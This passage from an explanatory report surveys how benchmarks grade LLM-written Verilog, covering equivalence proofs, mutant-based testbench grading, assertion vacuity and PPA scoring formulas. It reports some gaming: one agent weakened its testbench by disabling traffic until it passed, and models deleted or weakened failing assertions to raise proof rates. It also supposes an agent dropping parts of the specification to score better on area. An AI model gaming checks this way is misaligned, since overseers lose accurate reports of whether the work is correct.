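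The limit of 30 cycles also works differently from the paper's description. In the code, it is the longest run of agreement that the solver can assume, and a proof that succeeds within it covers every later cycle. If 30 cycles are not enough for a proof, the signals remain unproven and the submission fails. Ghorab and colleagues instead warn that the check may miss bugs that appear only after longer sequences.

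A low limit therefore mainly causes false rejects. For example, a correct submission for a circuit that delays its input by 40 cycles might give the internal registers different names. The solver can start with different data in the two delay lines, far enough from the outputs that the outputs agree for 30 cycles and then differ. No real run after reset would produce that state, but the induction cannot rule it out.

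Yosys tests pairs of corresponding signals separately, which allows partial credit. Ghorab and colleagues report partition coverage, the percentage of a design's logic partitions that the tool proves equivalent. A module with two of its three partitions proven equivalent has 67% partition coverage but fails the full check. Qwen3-Coder averaged 66.8% partition coverage, against 23.4% for full equivalence. One wrong control signal can make a module unusable even when its partition coverage is high.

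### Correct designs that fail the proof

Reset behaviour can make a correct design fail the proof, just as a permitted extra cycle of delay can. In one VeriThoughts example, the reference register has a synchronous reset, but the language model that wrote the task description from the reference called the reset asynchronous. A second model implemented the description correctly, and the check reported a mismatch.

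Such errors were common among the rejected answers. Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues had an expert review 100 examples from their dataset, half of which had passed the equivalence check.

| Result of the check | No error found | Only the description wrong | Only the generated code wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (50) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not equivalent (50) | 0 | 33 | 8 | 9 |

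The expert found no false accepts in this small sample. But in 33 of the 50 mismatches, the code did what the description asked. A mismatch shows that two designs differ, and someone still has to determine which is wrong.

Reference designs can be wrong even after years of use. Bhadra found that RTLLM's reference divider fails its own testbench in Icarus, giving a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123. An equivalence check against that reference would reject every correct divider.

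### Proofs that do not finish

Formal checks can also be inconclusive, which Alvanaki and colleagues record as a separate outcome from equivalent and non-equivalent. NotSoTiny and RTL-BenchLS count only proven designs as passes, so an inconclusive result lowers a model's score as much as a wrong design does.

Formal checks are more likely to run out of time on large designs. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), agents turn a netlist back into readable RTL, and a formal tool checks their work. The two final proofs for each design together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds, and each proof was allowed 600 seconds. The paper still says that these proofs limit how large a design can be. Bhadra allows 60 seconds for a similar check in Yosys, which is too short for some multipliers.

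The netlist project makes the proofs easier by dividing each design into small pieces and treating the registers that a piece reads as ordinary inputs, so each proof involves only combinational logic. This works if both versions of the design keep the same registers. The check is stricter than necessary because it also covers register values that the circuit can never hold. If a piece is correct only for values that the circuit can hold, the system switches to a sequential proof.

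Predicting equivalence with a trained model would be faster than proving it but is much less reliable. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports 68.1% accuracy for one such model, DeepRTL2. Rerunning accepted designs under new conditions can also expose some faults, but it covers fewer cases than a proof.

Ghorab and colleagues dealt with tool failures by removing tasks in advance. They checked each reference against itself with their standard script and kept the task only if the proof succeeded. This left 1,114 of the 3,062 tasks (36%). The scores therefore apply only to designs that the script can handle, which may not be typical of Tiny Tapeout projects.

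The filter does not remove every tool problem either. When the tool compares a design with itself, the internal signal names and logic structure match. A correct submission with a different structure is harder to prove equivalent, so it may fail even though the reference passed.

### Comparing three benchmarks

RTL-BenchLS uses the same kind of filter on a larger scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected Verilog from open-source projects and training datasets, and kept 10,028 designs that compiled and that a commercial tool could prove equivalent to themselves. They grade combinational designs with Cadence's Conformal and designs with registers with Cadence's JasperGold.

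In the main task, a model describes a design in plain language and then rebuilds the code from its own description. The original design serves as the reference, so no one needs to write a specification or testbench. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 23.1% of the 420 designs. When models had to restore a missing block of code, the best result was 28.2%. When they had to fix 108 bugs from real repositories, the best result was 12.0%, even though they received the faulty code along with the bug report.

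| Benchmark | Task | Equivalence check | Tasks or designs | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriThoughts | Write a module from a description | Yosys, 50 steps from all-zero registers | 291 | 92.6% |
| NotSoTiny | Restore a missing module from the surrounding code | Yosys, induction with k = 30 | 1,114 | 23.4% |
| RTL-BenchLS | Describe a design, then rebuild it | Conformal and JasperGold | 420 tested, of 10,028 | 23.1% |

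OpenAI's o3 reached 92.6% on VeriThoughts, which also uses formal checking, so formal checking alone does not explain the low scores on NotSoTiny and RTL-BenchLS. The tasks are very different. VeriThoughts describes the required behaviour and names every port, while in NotSoTiny the model must infer both from the surrounding code. In RTL-BenchLS, the model describes a design and then rebuilds it from that description, so any detail it omits is lost.

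The success rate also depends on the designs. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at the same describe-and-rebuild task on 62.2% of designs from VerilogEval and 23.1% of those in their own collection.

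## How are generated testbenches and assertions graded?

In some tasks the agent writes a test instead of a design. Pinckney and colleagues include 255 such problems in CVDP. The agent writes only stimulus (the input sequences that drive a design) in 86 of them, a checker that compares outputs with expected values in 71, and assertions in 98. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, no model passed more than 25% of the one-shot problems in any of these groups, and many answers were not valid code.

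An evaluator can check whether a test works by running it on a correct design, which it should accept, and on mutants, which it should reject.

### A test that catches seven of ten mutants

Suppose an agent writes this test for the 4-bit counter that stops at 15:

```verilog
reset = 1;
@(posedge clk); #1;
if (count !== 0) errors = errors + 1;
reset = 0;
for (i = 1; i <= 20; i = i + 1) begin
    @(posedge clk); #1;
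    if (count !== (i < 15 ? i : 15)) errors = errors + 1;
end
```

The test resets the counter once, then checks `count` after each of the next 20 clock edges. The correct counter passes. The evaluator then runs the test on ten mutants, each with one fault.

| Fault | First failed check |
|---|---|
| Resets to 1 instead of 0 | At reset |
| Resets when `reset` is 0 instead of 1 | At reset |
| Adds two | Edge 1 |
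| Counts down | Edge 1 |
| Stops at 7 | Edge 8 |
| Stops at 14 | Edge 15 |
| Wraps round after 15 | Edge 16 |
| Ignores `reset` while `count` is between 1 and 14 | None |
| Ignores `reset` while `count` is 15 | None |
| Resets asynchronously | None |

The test misses three mutants because it never resets a running counter. Raising `reset` at 7 and again at 15 would catch two of them. To catch the asynchronous version, the test would have to raise `reset` between two clock edges and check `count` before the second edge.

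Running the correct design matters as much as running the mutants. A test that always reports an error catches all ten mutants, but it is useless because it also rejects the correct counter.

The share of mutants a testbench must judge correctly to pass depends on the benchmark. AutoEval, which extends the VerilogEval problems, compares a generated testbench's pass/fail result on each mutant with that of a reference testbench. By default, it requires the results to match on 80% of the mutants. *PRO-V-R1* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters for circuits with registers. Its agent wrote testbenches that accepted the correct design for 80% of problems, against 73% for a baseline system. When the testbench also had to match the reference on every mutant, the figures fell to 61% and 28%, widening the gap from 7 points to 33.

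The score also depends on which mutants are used. Without the three reset faults at the bottom of the table, the same test would have a perfect score. Some mutants are impossible to catch. If a mutation tool changes `count != 4'd15` to `count < 4'd15`, the counter behaves as before, because `count` never exceeds 15. Evaluators have to remove such equivalent mutants, or even a perfect test will lose points.

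### Why coverage alone is not enough

If the agent deleted both `if` lines from the test, the inputs would stay the same, so the test would still run every line and branch of the correct counter. But it would catch none of the mutants. An evaluator that graded only code coverage would give both versions of the test the same score.

The original test also has full line and branch coverage, even though it misses three mutants. Toggle coverage, which records whether each signal has both risen and fallen, hints at the problem because `reset` never rises again after the start.

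CVDP's stimulus problems use coverage as the pass criterion, with a threshold that experts set for each design. This suits a task that requires only inputs, but the score does not show whether a model can find bugs. In *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a small model's pass rate on an adapted version of these problems rose from 28.4% to 69.2% after training on coverage feedback. The project deliberately excluded bug detection. Higher coverage may do little to improve bug detection. *CovR* (2026), another stimulus generator, improved coverage by 18.95% on average but the mutation detection score by only 1.19%. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (2026) points out that a test can also reach its coverage target with invalid inputs, but does not measure how often this happens.

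Low coverage is still a useful warning. In *FIXME*, Wan, Wong and colleagues found that low-coverage testbenches missed roughly 30% of the errors in model-written reference models. Research on ordinary software also points to the limits of coverage. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness once researchers control for the suite's size, while mutant detection does correlate with the detection of real faults.

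### Combining mutants and coverage

*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires both. Each of its 95 tasks gives an agent a specification and a list of ports, and asks for a complete UVM testbench. The agent can simulate the correct design but can't read its code. Experts reviewed ten mutants for each task and kept only those that compile and behave visibly differently on legal inputs. The testbench must also contain a reference model that predicts the design's outputs. The evaluator checks this model separately on hidden input sequences.

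The best system was GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold:

| Requirement | Tasks that met it |
|---|---|
| Testbench compiles | 100% |
| Testbench accepts the correct design | 94.7% |
| Reference model predicts every output correctly | 70.5% |
| Testbench catches all ten mutants | 55.8% |
| Line, condition, branch and toggle coverage all reach 90% | 36.8% |
| All of the above | 21.1% |

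Its testbenches caught 85.8% of the mutants on average, so many of the testbenches that failed the all-or-nothing rule missed only a few. The average alone doesn't show how often a testbench missed at least one mutant.

Testbenches often met the coverage requirement or caught every mutant, but not both. Of the 35 tasks that met the coverage requirement, ten had a testbench that missed at least one mutant. Of the 53 testbenches that caught every mutant, 28 fell short on coverage. Requiring both makes sense for large designs, since ten mutants can't test every part of a design with thousands of lines.

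One of the tasks was a FIFO, a queue that returns data in the order it arrived. The agent's testbench made more than 16,000 observations without an error, met all four coverage thresholds and had a perfect reference model, but it caught only four of the ten mutants. One that it missed let new data in while the clock was high, instead of capturing it at the rising edge. The testbench changed its data only while the clock was low, so this mutant behaved like the correct design, and more comparisons with the same timing would not have exposed it.

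An agent can also get a testbench to accept the correct design by testing less. On a harder task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got its first pass after removing a troublesome kind of traffic from a long stretch of the test. After it later changed the random inputs and errors returned, it restored an older version and disabled some traffic again. The final testbench ran without errors on the correct design during development, but its reference model was wrong at 1,888 of 24,561 points in the hidden check.

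### What a proved assertion can miss

An assertion is a rule that a design must always obey. A formal tool can try to prove that no sequence of inputs breaks it. This SystemVerilog assertion covers the counter's behaviour at 15:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk)
    !reset && count == 4'd15 |=> count == 4'd15);
```

The part before `|=>` is the condition, and the part after it must hold at the next clock edge. This assertion requires a counter at 15 to stay there unless `reset` is 1. The table compares it with three less useful assertions, all of which compile.

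| Assertion | True of the correct counter? | Can its condition occur? | Catches the wrapping counter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If `count` is above 15, it is 0 at the next edge | Yes | No | No |
| If `reset` is 0, `count` is at most 15 at the next edge | Yes | Yes | No |
| If `reset` is 0 and `count` is 15, it is still 15 at the next edge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If `reset` is 0 and `count` is 15, it is 0 at the next edge | No | Yes | No |

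The first assertion is vacuous because it holds only when its condition never occurs. A proof rate that includes vacuous proofs counts it as a success. The second passes a vacuity check, but its conclusion is true of any 4-bit number, so it can't catch a faulty counter. The last one describes the wrapping counter. A model might write it after reading faulty code, and the assertion would pass on the buggy design and fail on the correct one.

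Proof rates are a poor target for the same reason. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* warns that a system that searches mainly for provable assertions may favour weak or vacuous ones.

Two other metrics measure how much of the design an assertion involves. The cone of influence is all the logic that can affect the signals in the assertion. Proof coverage counts only the logic the tool needs to prove the assertion. For the second assertion in the table, the cone of influence includes the whole counter because all of the counter's logic affects `count`, but the proof needs none of that logic.

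Mutants test an assertion more directly, and *AssertGen* (2025) calls them the most stringent measure of its power. Even the useful assertion above accepts a counter that stops at 14, because the counter never reaches 15 to trigger the check. Evaluators therefore usually grade a set of assertions together. *AssertCoder* (2025) reports both the average number of mutants that each assertion catches and the share that the whole set catches. The average can mislead because it doesn't show whether the assertions catch the same mutants. If there are ten mutants and each of ten assertions catches one, the average is always one, but the set catches 10% of the mutants if every assertion catches the same one and all of them if each catches a different one.

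### Results from two assertion benchmarks

*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on writing assertions for 342 modules from BaseJump STL, an open-source library used in manufactured chips. Each model saw the module's code and gave one answer per module. VC Formal, a commercial tool from Synopsys, then checked the assertions.

| Measure | Average across models |
|---|---|
| Modules for which the assertions compiled | 67.1% |
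| Assertions proved non-vacuously | 82.1% |
| Assertions proved only vacuously | 2.7% |
| Eligible injected faults caught | 70.2% |
| Formal core covered | 36.2% |

The formal core is the part of the design that the proofs depend on. Coverage of it fell from 75.5% for modules at the bottom of the library's hierarchy to 5.9% at the second-highest level. A perfect score was possible because the benchmark includes only modules with a reference set of assertions that catches every eligible fault and leaves no statement outside the core. Eligible faults are those left after Nie and colleagues removed, by hand, the ones that assertions can't meaningfully detect. They describe this manual filtering as the benchmark's main limitation.

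Ranking the models by proof rate would have been misleading. GPT-5.5 had the third-lowest proof rate, 76.8%, but caught 84.5% of the faults, more than any model except Kimi K2.6. Qwen 3.6 Max had the highest proof rate, 95.2%, but caught 70.4%. These comparisons are rough because they cover only runs that the tool could evaluate, and the models' output failed to compile on different modules.

All these figures come from correct code, so a model could do well by restating what the code does. A second experiment used 28 pairs of correct and buggy designs. The models received the buggy code, a correct specification, and instructions to follow the specification. The evaluator ran each set of assertions on both versions and labeled a version buggy if any assertion failed.

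Of the 336 assertion sets, 211 could run on both versions. These flagged 184 of the buggy designs (87%) but also 122 of the correct ones (58%), so 40% of their "buggy" verdicts were wrong. A set that always failed would have flagged every bug, with 50% of its verdicts wrong. A useful set has to flag the buggy version and accept the correct one. Based on these totals, only 62 to 89 of the 211 sets (29% to 42%) did both.

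Letting models revise their assertions helped, but not steadily. Nie and colleagues gave five models up to seven rounds of feedback from the formal tool on 40 modules. On average, the non-vacuous proof rate rose by 21.1 percentage points and fault detection by 10.6. But models often deleted or weakened assertions that failed, which raised the proof rate and could reduce the number of faults caught.

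In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that syntax and proof rates overstate the quality of generated assertions. Their main test is harder because the models see only a specification, as they would before the design was written. It covers 83 complete designs, each with 20 single-fault mutants, and uses a formal equivalence check to remove mutants that behave like the original. The evaluator discards assertions that fail on the correct design before counting the faults caught, so false alarms can't raise the score.

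Across six models, 78% to 95% of the assertion sets had valid syntax. The assertions' cone of influence covered 37% to 66% of the design, but proof coverage was 9% to 23%, and the assertions caught 5% to 12% of the faults. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on syntax and on the share of assertions proved, but Claude caught slightly more faults (11.7% against 10.2%). Combining the assertions from three runs raised the highest share of faults caught to 18.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

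Better models may explain only part of the much higher fault detection in HierSVA. Its models were newer, but they also saw the correct code and worked on library modules instead of complete systems.

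## How are synthesis results turned into a score?

Correct designs can differ widely in power, performance and area (PPA). Many evaluators therefore synthesise each design that passes the functional checks and give more credit to efficient ones.

Without those checks, an agent could raise its score by leaving out part of the specification, which usually saves hardware. The wrapping counter needs no comparison with 15, so it should be smaller than the correct counter. An evaluator with the ten-cycle testbench would accept it and give it a higher score for being smaller. For this reason, Bhadra requires correctness before scoring PPA, but notes that the protection depends on the quality of the testbench.

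### What synthesis reports

For a custom chip, the area is the total area of the standard cells in the netlist. For an FPGA, evaluators usually count look-up tables instead. To measure speed, a timing tool adds up the delays along each path between registers. The slowest path is the critical path, and its slack is the time it leaves unused in each clock period. Negative slack means the circuit is too slow for its clock. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues calculate delay as the clock period minus the critical path's slack, so a 10 ns clock period and 7 ns of slack give a delay of 3 ns.

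A circuit's power use includes the small current its cells leak all the time and the extra current they draw when signals switch between 0 and 1. The extra current depends on what the circuit is doing, which can't be determined from synthesis alone. *PipeRTL* (2026), a method for improving pipelined designs, relies on the default switching rates in Design Compiler. Bhadra's flow also uses no recorded activity, and its power estimates have a correlation of about 0.90 with area across 60 reference designs. A score that counts both power and area therefore counts much of the same information twice.

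A power estimate is more informative when it uses recorded switching activity. In *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuild circuits that they can run but not inspect. The evaluator simulates each rebuilt circuit on a fixed workload and estimates power from the recorded switching. Estimates based on both switching activity and routed wires can be quite accurate. Wang and colleagues measured the power of 11 accelerator designs on an FPGA board, and the results ranged from 0.6% below such estimates to 3.5% above them.

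These values mean little on their own. An area of 200 square micrometres might be excellent for a multiplier but terrible for a 4-bit counter, and the same code has a different area in another cell library. Evaluators therefore synthesise a reference design under settings that must closely match the submission's, then divide the submission's values by the reference's. *HYPERHEURIST* (2026), which uses a model to search for better versions of a design, keeps the library, clock, input and output delays, and electrical loads the same for all candidates, so that differences in PPA reflect only the code.

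### The Hardware Quality Index

Fu and colleagues combine area, delay and synthesis warnings in their Hardware Quality Index (HQI). A design that fails parsing, synthesis or simulation scores zero. For the others, the evaluator first calculates a cost:

cost = 0.5 × (area ÷ reference area) + 0.5 × (delay ÷ reference delay) + 0.1 × excess warnings

score = min(100 ÷ cost, 100)

Excess warnings are those beyond the number the reference produces. The weights of the two ratios add up to 1, so the reference has a cost of 1 and a score of 100. A design with twice the area and twice the delay has a cost of 2 and a score of 50.

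Suppose a correct submission is 20% larger and 10% faster than the reference and produces two extra warnings. Its cost is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.25, so it scores 80. Without the warnings, the same circuit would have a cost of 1.05 and score about 95.

The warning term has no upper limit. Ten excess warnings add 1.0 to the cost, so a submission that synthesises to the same circuit as the reference could score 50. Fu and colleagues describe warnings as a soft signal and give them a small coefficient, but it multiplies a count, while area and delay enter the cost as ratios. The count also depends on which coding habits the tool warns about.

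The cap at 100 hides improvements over the reference. A design with half the reference's area and half its delay would score 200 without the cap, but gets 100, the same as a copy of the reference. Even with the cap, a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on the other. A design with half the reference's area and 50% more delay still scores 100, because its area and delay terms add up to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

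### How much the index adds to a pass rate

To score a model, Fu and colleagues take its best result from five attempts at each task, then compute a weighted average over the 176 tasks with a usable reference. Weights range from 1 to 24, with more complex tasks counting for more. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest score, 85.1. Its average over single attempts was 78.5.

Across 32 models, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five attempts was on average 7.5 points higher than its HQI. Fu and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate how ready the designs are for hardware. But the pass rate counts all tasks equally, while the HQI gives more weight to complex tasks, which models solve less often. The paper also reports the share of tasks solved with the complexity weights applied, which is much closer to the HQI. The table shows the two models with the largest gaps reported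 in the paper.

| Model | Tasks solved, equal weights | Tasks solved, complexity weights | HQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 62.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 54.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 |

Across all 32 models, the weighted share is on average only 1.2 points higher than the index, and for 11 models the index is higher. The comparison is imperfect because the share includes 26 tasks without a usable reference. Still, most of the 7.5-point gap seems to come from how the tasks are weighted, and little from inefficient circuits.

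Models also rank differently by HQI than by pass rate. GPT-4.1 falls from 14th to 17th, while GPT-5.4-Pro rises from ninth to second. Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to designs that closely match expert quality. However, GPT-5.4-Pro is also second by the weighted share of tasks solved, which ignores circuit quality. Task weighting may therefore explain some of the rise, but perhaps not all of it, because the paper reports that weighting all tasks equally moves no model by more than three places in the HQI ranking.

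The ranking also changes little with different coefficients or cell libraries. Fu and colleagues tried ten sets of coefficients, including area only, delay only and a tripled warning penalty. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.985, where 1 means an identical order. They also synthesised the passing designs with two older cell libraries, and the correlation stayed above 0.99.

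This stability offers limited reassurance because the order depends mainly on which tasks each model solves. Bhadra's results show how little the quality term can contribute on small tasks. Seven models produced 235 passing designs, and 142 of those (60.4%) matched the reference's PPA score to within one part in a million. Synthesis tools often reduce different correct descriptions of a simple circuit to nearly the same netlist. Each model's average PPA score on the tasks it passed was between 0.991 and 1.022, where 1 matches the reference. These small differences are hard to interpret because each average covers a different set of tasks, and weaker models tend to pass only the easier ones.

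### Other ways to combine the ratios

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues score area, delay and power separately and average the three. If r is the submission's value divided by the reference's, each score is

2 − min(r, 2),

which they report as a percentage. Matching the reference gives 100%, while a design with twice the reference's value gets zero, the same as one that fails simulation. Scores above 100% are possible, unlike in the HQI.

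Bhadra inverts the three ratios so that higher is better, takes their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), caps the result at 1.5, and rescales it so that 1.5 becomes 100. Copying the reference earns 66.7. *VeriAgent* (2026), a system in which several agents write and optimise hardware code, reports 1 ÷ (delay × area × power) relative to the reference, with no cap.

The formulas can rank the same designs differently. The table shows their scores for five hypothetical designs, all of which are correct, meet their clock target and produce no extra warnings.

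| Area, delay and power relative to the reference | Fu and colleagues | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Bhadra | *VeriAgent* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 1.00 |
| 1.2, 0.9, 1.2 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 61.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 100 | 116.7 | 92.4 | 2.67 |
| 0.1, 2, 2 | 95.2 | 63.3 | 90.5 | 2.50 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 50.0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0.13 |

The fourth design uses a tenth of the area but twice the power, and is half as fast. It scores well below the second design under Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' formula, well above it under Bhadra's, and the same under the HQI, which ignores power. Bhadra uses this design to show that the cap at 1.5 doesn't prevent one very good ratio from outweighing two bad ones. Separate limits for each measure would prevent this, but GateTruth doesn't have them.

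No formula is right for every chip, since a battery-powered sensor and a data-centre processor need different compromises. *POET* (2026), which optimises mainly for power, argues that weighted sums can express such a preference only if someone tunes the weights by hand. Published weights vary. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026), for example, gives 0.4 to the worst slack, 0.3 to the total negative slack over all paths that are too slow, and 0.15 each to area and power, so timing makes up 70% of the score.

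Slack is also awkward to express as a ratio because it can be close to zero. The same paper reports improvement in slack as a percentage of the original value. By that measure, a gain of 10 picoseconds is a 10% improvement if slack starts at −100 picoseconds, but a 1,000% improvement if it starts at −1. A few designs that started close to their clock target could dominate an average of such percentages.

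### How good is the reference?

A score relative to a reference depends on how much effort went into the reference. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, trained a small model separately on each of 49 designs from the second version of RTLLM, using synthesis results as the reward. On the 44 designs that every compared system completed, the product of area, delay and power was 65.1% lower than for the benchmark's references. The best earlier agent achieved a 26.1% reduction, but that figure came from another paper, and the agent used a different underlying model, GPT-4o-mini.

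The size of the reduction also depends on the type of average. The 65.1% reduction is based on a geometric mean, and an arithmetic mean of the same ratios gives 47.3%.

The search made about 1,600 attempts per design and kept the best one that passed RTLLM's testbench. The reward gave PPA ten times the weight of functional correctness, but only designs that passed simulation could earn the PPA part. Bhadra found that the median RTLLM testbench misses about a quarter of inserted faults, so some of the savings may come from functions that the testbench doesn't check.

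The reference designs in ChiProgramBench are much harder to beat. Gou and colleagues started from open-source circuits, restructured the arithmetic, switched off the clock to idle registers and tuned the synthesis. They kept a change only if the outputs still matched in simulation and the product of power, area and delay fell. The score is the same kind of product as in *VeriAgent*, and a submission receives it only if it passes every hidden test.

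Six agents made 648 attempts, of which 102 passed every test and 11 also beat the reference on the combined score. The median passing design was about as fast as the reference but was 29% larger and used 33% more power. The same submissions would have scored higher against the original open-source circuits.

Synthesis tools simplify logic themselves, so a rewrite that looks more efficient in the code may produce the same circuit. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (2026) addresses this with 36 pairs of code, each with a deliberately inefficient version and an expert-optimised one. The experts chose inefficiencies that remain even after advanced synthesis. Agents start from the inefficient version, and the evaluator compares their result with the optimised one.

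A single reference also favours one compromise between area, speed and power. *Pluto* (Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues, 2025) provides several references for each of its 114 problems. Each is Pareto-optimal, meaning that none of the others is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The best models solved 78.3% of the problems on the first attempt, but their efficiency scores for area, delay and power were only 64% to 66% of the expert level. If failed answers count as zero in these averages, as they do in the HQI, much of the shortfall is due to wrong designs rather than inefficient ones.

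### Requiring a minimum improvement

A benchmark that uses a threshold doesn't have to combine the measures into one number. AIChipBench, the accelerator benchmark from the first section, uses a threshold for tasks in which agents speed up a working design. Four agents each made 96 attempts on each of four accelerators, starting from the reference design.

An attempt counts as an improvement if it meets all three conditions:

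- the design still passes every correctness check
- throughput ÷ original throughput ≥ 1.05
- look-up tables ÷ original look-up tables ≤ 1.02

Throughput is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the accelerator processes per second. The evaluator assumes a clock of 126 MHz, so an agent can raise throughput only by reducing the number of clock cycles per token. The smallest of the four accelerators takes about 31.5 million cycles per token, or 4.0 tokens per second, and uses about 61,800 look-up tables. To count as an improvement, a new version must take at most 30.0 million cycles per token and use at most about 63,000 look-up tables.

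Of the 1,536 attempts, 965 kept the design correct, and 569 of those met the full rule. Every attempt started with a correct design, but 571 ended without one. In 377 of these, the agent reached its limit on time, tool calls or output while the design was still broken. In the other 194, it submitted a faulty design. A score based only on correct submissions would have left out these failures.

The rule is easy to interpret but discards information. A design that is 4% faster counts as a failure, and one that is 40% faster counts the same as one that is 5% faster. A design that doubles the speed also fails if it uses 3% more look-up tables. Most successes were not borderline on speed, though, as the median throughput gain was about 14% on each accelerator.

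A task also needs a threshold for every measure that matters. In one of Bhadra's tasks, an agent must reduce the area of a signal filter by at least 30%, with no limit on how much slower the filter may become. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the area by 45% and the estimated power by 63%, but the worst timing slack fell by 1.555 ns. The evaluator recorded a success, although few engineers would accept that loss of speed without questioning it.

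*Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) sets targets for one or more PPA measures and requires an agent to meet every target after placement and routing. It reports a separate score for partial progress, which distinguishes an agent that narrowly misses a target from one that achieves nothing.

### Library, clock target and tool settings

Dividing by a reference removes only the effects that the submission and the reference share. If the submission uses many adders and the reference uses few, a library with a compact adder cell will improve the submission's ratio. Individual results can therefore change with the library even when model rankings, which average over many tasks, stay almost the same.

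The clock target matters because synthesis tools can trade area for speed. A tool can use small, slow cells everywhere if the target is easy, but it needs larger cells or extra logic on the slow paths if the target is harder. Two designs with similar areas at an easy target may therefore have different areas at a harder one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues use a 10 ns clock for every design. Bhadra uses 10 ns for 56 tasks and between 12 and 20 ns for the four with the heaviest arithmetic, arguing that a single target would be trivial for some circuits and impossible for others. A design that misses its target scores zero, and one that meets it gets more credit for extra slack, even though a chip running at the target clock may not benefit.

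Some synthesis settings make optimizations that the agent would otherwise have to make. Retiming, for example, lets the tool move registers to balance the delays between them. *PipeRTL* makes similar changes before synthesis, and it reduced area by an average of 7.1% without retiming and 5.4% with it. Scoring the method without retiming would therefore overstate its benefit to a project that uses retiming.

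A design can lose all credit for a timing violation. If a signal reaches a register too soon after a clock edge, it can overwrite the old value before the register has captured it. This is a hold violation, and slowing the clock doesn't fix it. Gou and colleagues treat the delay of a design with this violation as infinite, which makes its PPA score zero. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues' timing tool reported a delay of zero for a few designs, so the scores for those designs no longer reflected speed.

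### When later stages contradict the estimate

Timing figures calculated before routing rely on assumptions about the wires. Wang and colleagues checked their results by placing and routing all 965 correct designs three times with different random seeds. They then applied the same limits to the average throughput and look-up table count, calculating throughput from the clock speed each routed design achieved.

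| | Met the rule after routing | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Met the rule before routing (569) | 495 | 74 |
| Did not meet it before routing (967) | 33 | 934 |

So 13% of the 569 apparent improvements no longer qualified. Some may have failed only because a routing run did not finish, since the rule required all three runs to finish and 40 of the 965 designs had at least one that did not. Another 33 attempts now qualified, so the total fell only to 528, and the four agents stayed in the same order. The estimate was therefore adequate for comparing these agents but less reliable for judging whether a particular design was better.

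The reference for the smallest accelerator shows how an estimate can be wrong. Wang and colleagues made an optimised version that was estimated to be 12.0% faster at 126 MHz while using about 300 more look-up tables. After routing, it reached 126 MHz with only one of the three seeds. The average clock was 125.3 MHz, the gain was 11.4%, and the number of look-up tables fell slightly. These errors are small, but they could change the verdict on a design close to either limit.

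The risk is greater when agents can run the evaluator's estimate themselves, because they may find changes that improve only the estimate. ChiProgramBench gives agents the timing tool and cell library that its evaluator uses, with statistical estimates of wire delay. In one attempt to rebuild a signal-processing circuit, GPT-6 Astra tried several multiplier and memory structures and timed each version this way. Its final design passed all 101 hidden tests and was about as fast as the reference, with 15.8% more area and 17.3% more power. Gou and colleagues don't place or route the submissions, so it is unknown whether the design would keep its speed on a finished chip.

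## How are the checks combined into one grade?

After compiling, simulating and synthesising a submission, an evaluator has several yes-or-no results and perhaps measurements of area and delay. Which submission ranks first can depend on how these are combined into one grade, even when every check is accurate.

### Four rules applied to five counters

Suppose five agents submit versions of the 4-bit counter, and the evaluator simulates and synthesises every version that compiles. The areas are invented.

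| Submission | Compiles | Passes simulation | Synthesises | Area relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Bulky: correct, but twice the size | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Wrapping: returns to 0 after 15 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Looping: correct, but uses the `while` loop | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Undeclared: lacks the word `reg` | No | Not run | Not run | None |

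The strictest rule passes a submission only if it compiles, passes simulation and synthesises. A ladder gives one point for each of these stages, in that order, and stops at the first failure. A weighted sum gives credit for each check regardless of the others, for example:

score = 0.2 × compiles + 0.3 × passes simulation + 0.2 × synthesises + 0.3 × (reference area ÷ area)

The last rule gives a quality score only to submissions that pass every required check. Here the score is 100 × (reference area ÷ submission's area), capped at 100.

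| Submission | All checks required | Ladder | Weighted sum | Quality after correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pass | 3 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Bulky | Pass | 3 | 0.85 | 50 |
| Wrapping | Fail | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Looping | Fail | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Undeclared | Fail | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Requiring designs to pass every check rejects the wrong ones, but it gives the plain and bulky counters the same grade and fails a design for a missing keyword just as it does for a wrong function. Adding a quality score gives the two correct designs different grades. The Hardware Quality Index from the previous section works this way.

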